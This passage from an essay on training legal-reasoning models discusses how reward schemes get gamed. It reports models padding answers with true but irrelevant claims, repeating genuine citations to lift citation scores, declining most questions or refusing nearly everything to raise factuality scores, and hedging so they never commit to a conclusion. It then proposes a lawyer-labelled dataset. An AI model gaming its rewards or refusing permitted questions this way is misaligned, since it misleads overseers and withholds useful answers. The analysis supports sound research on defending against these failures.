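**Padding.** In Amatya and colleagues' version of the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* method, 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. A summary of Ms Dunn's case could similarly raise its score by adding that storage companies rent units to customers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes giving credit only for parts of an answer that are both correct and necessary, so that sentence would earn none.

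*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reward based on the proportion of a model's statute citations that are genuine, which a model can also raise by repeating real citations. An answer that cites two real statutes and two invented ones scores 50%. If it cites each real statute five times, 10 of its 12 citations are genuine and the score rises to 83%, although both invented statutes are still there. Counting each statute only once would prevent this.

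**Refusing or saying nothing definite.** KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than two-thirds sure. The released model declined most questions on a hard factual test, and its score rose because the scoring ignored questions it declined. Some of the researchers' own training runs ended with the model refusing nearly everything.

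*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose reward depended on surface features such as the number of citations. The model learned to write answers that never committed to a conclusion. Every case name it produced had the right form, so a format check caught nothing. The study recommends rewarding correct conclusions and counting only citations found in a case-law database. The second change would exclude invented cases, but not real cases cited for points they don't support.

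A reward that penalises only overstatement encourages needless hedging. Under such a reward, the safest sentence about Ms Dunn's case is "The court may have suggested that emailing a closed address might not be notice." This overstates nothing, but it is useless to a lawyer who needs to know what the court decided.

A reward for preserving qualifiers should therefore penalise both increases and decreases in certainty. The measure in *From 'May' to 'Is'* could supply this reward, because its judge model compares two texts and records whether the second sounds more or less certain. The judge's ratings matched the average of 129 people's ratings better than a typical individual's did. But the people often disagreed with one another, so the reward would be noisy. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a more specific method, a checklist for whether a summary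 drops words such as "may" or turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. Both tools were designed for evaluation, so using them to train a model would be a further step.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, instructs its judge model to rate a statement "fully supported" if the source supports "most information" in it. Suppose a court held that emailing an address the company knew was closed is not notice. The summary "The court held that emailing a closed address is not notice" could still be rated fully supported, because it omits only the company's knowledge. Claims that are too broad often leave out just one condition, so a judge that accepts mostly supported statements will miss many of them. Training with such a judge may even teach a model to make these claims.

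*DR Tulu* (2025) uses a similar citation reward for an open research model. The reward gives 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial support, along with credit for relevant sources and working citations. When Singha Roy and colleagues later tested DR Tulu, most of its main conclusions still lacked an important qualification. The reward was clearly not enough to prevent these omissions, and telling whether it helped would require a comparison with a version of the model trained without it.

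The safest protection against a weak judge is to keep a separate judge for the final test. If the same judge scores the model during and after training, a rising score may mean only that the model has learned which errors that judge misses. People should also read a sample of the answers, because a model judge from another company may miss the same errors.

### What better training data would contain

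None of these rewards teaches a model to tell a holding from a dictum, and the existing labelled data would only partly help. *Data-Centric Machine Learning in the Legal Domain* (2022) uses 9,380 sentences from the Supreme Court of India, sorted into seven roles that include "ratio" but not "dictum". For *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible* (2025), annotators labelled 141 of 999 sentences from criminal judgments as holdings. They applied that label to any sentence that interpreted an abstract legal concept, whether or not the outcome depended on that interpretation, so a dictum about the meaning of a statute would be labelled a holding.

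No published study is known to have carried out the following proposal. Each training example would contain a full opinion, marked to show who wrote each part, and a statement about the opinion. Lawyers would label the statement and, if it was wrong, write the smallest correction needed to make it faithful. The table shows examples from the simple version of Ms Dunn's case, in which the closed email address was the only flaw in the sale.

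| Statement | Label | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "The court held that a storage company does not give notice by emailing an address it knows is closed." | Faithful | None |
| "The judge suggested that a text message would probably have been enough." | Faithful | None |
| "The court held that a text message is enough." | Status error | Change "held" to "suggested" and restore "probably" |
| "The court held that storage companies cannot give notice by email." | Breadth error | Restore the closed address and the company's knowledge |
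| "The judge suggested that emailing an address the company knows is closed is not notice." | Understated | Change "suggested" to "held" |
| "The court held that a letter to an empty house is not notice." | Not in the opinion | Say that the opinion does not address letters |

The understated example is meant to discourage needless hedging, and the last one is meant to teach the model to decline. The data should also include short summaries that leave out unimportant details, such as the furniture. Otherwise, the model might learn that every omission is an error and copy the whole opinion.

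A model could still pass by learning shortcuts, such as treating any sentence containing "probably" as a dictum. Writers can prevent this by producing two versions of an opinion that contain the same sentence but describe different disputes. In one version of Ms Dunn's case, nobody sent a text message, but the judge says that a text message is good notice. In the other, Larkfield sent one, and the judge uses the same words to rule against her. The sentence is a dictum in the first version and a holding in the second, so a model must work out what the parties were disputing to label both correctly.

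Training a model to state holdings at the right breadth requires several versions of each holding, graded from narrow to broad, like the six versions of *Donoghue v. Stevenson*. Lawyers would mark which conditions each version keeps and which it drops, rather than label one version as correct. Each label would also need a date, because a dictum can later become a holding, as the remark in *Howe* about attempted murder did in *Gotts*.

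At least two lawyers should label each example independently, working from the opinion itself. A statement that is a holding under some definitions but not others would need a "disputed" label, and the model would earn points for reporting that the definitions differ.

The same format would work for research papers, with labels for main results, unplanned comparisons, background and speculation. The conditions would be the participants and the length of the study. Papers would be cheaper to label than court opinions because researchers usually state their question in advance. Labelling court opinions would cost much more than CaseHOLD did, since a lawyer has to read each one. Demir's experiment suggests that 10,000 examples can change a small model's behaviour considerably, but choosing among six short options is much easier than finding the limits of a holding in a long opinion. A sensible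 first experiment would use a few hundred opinions and test the trained model on courts and subjects it had not seen.
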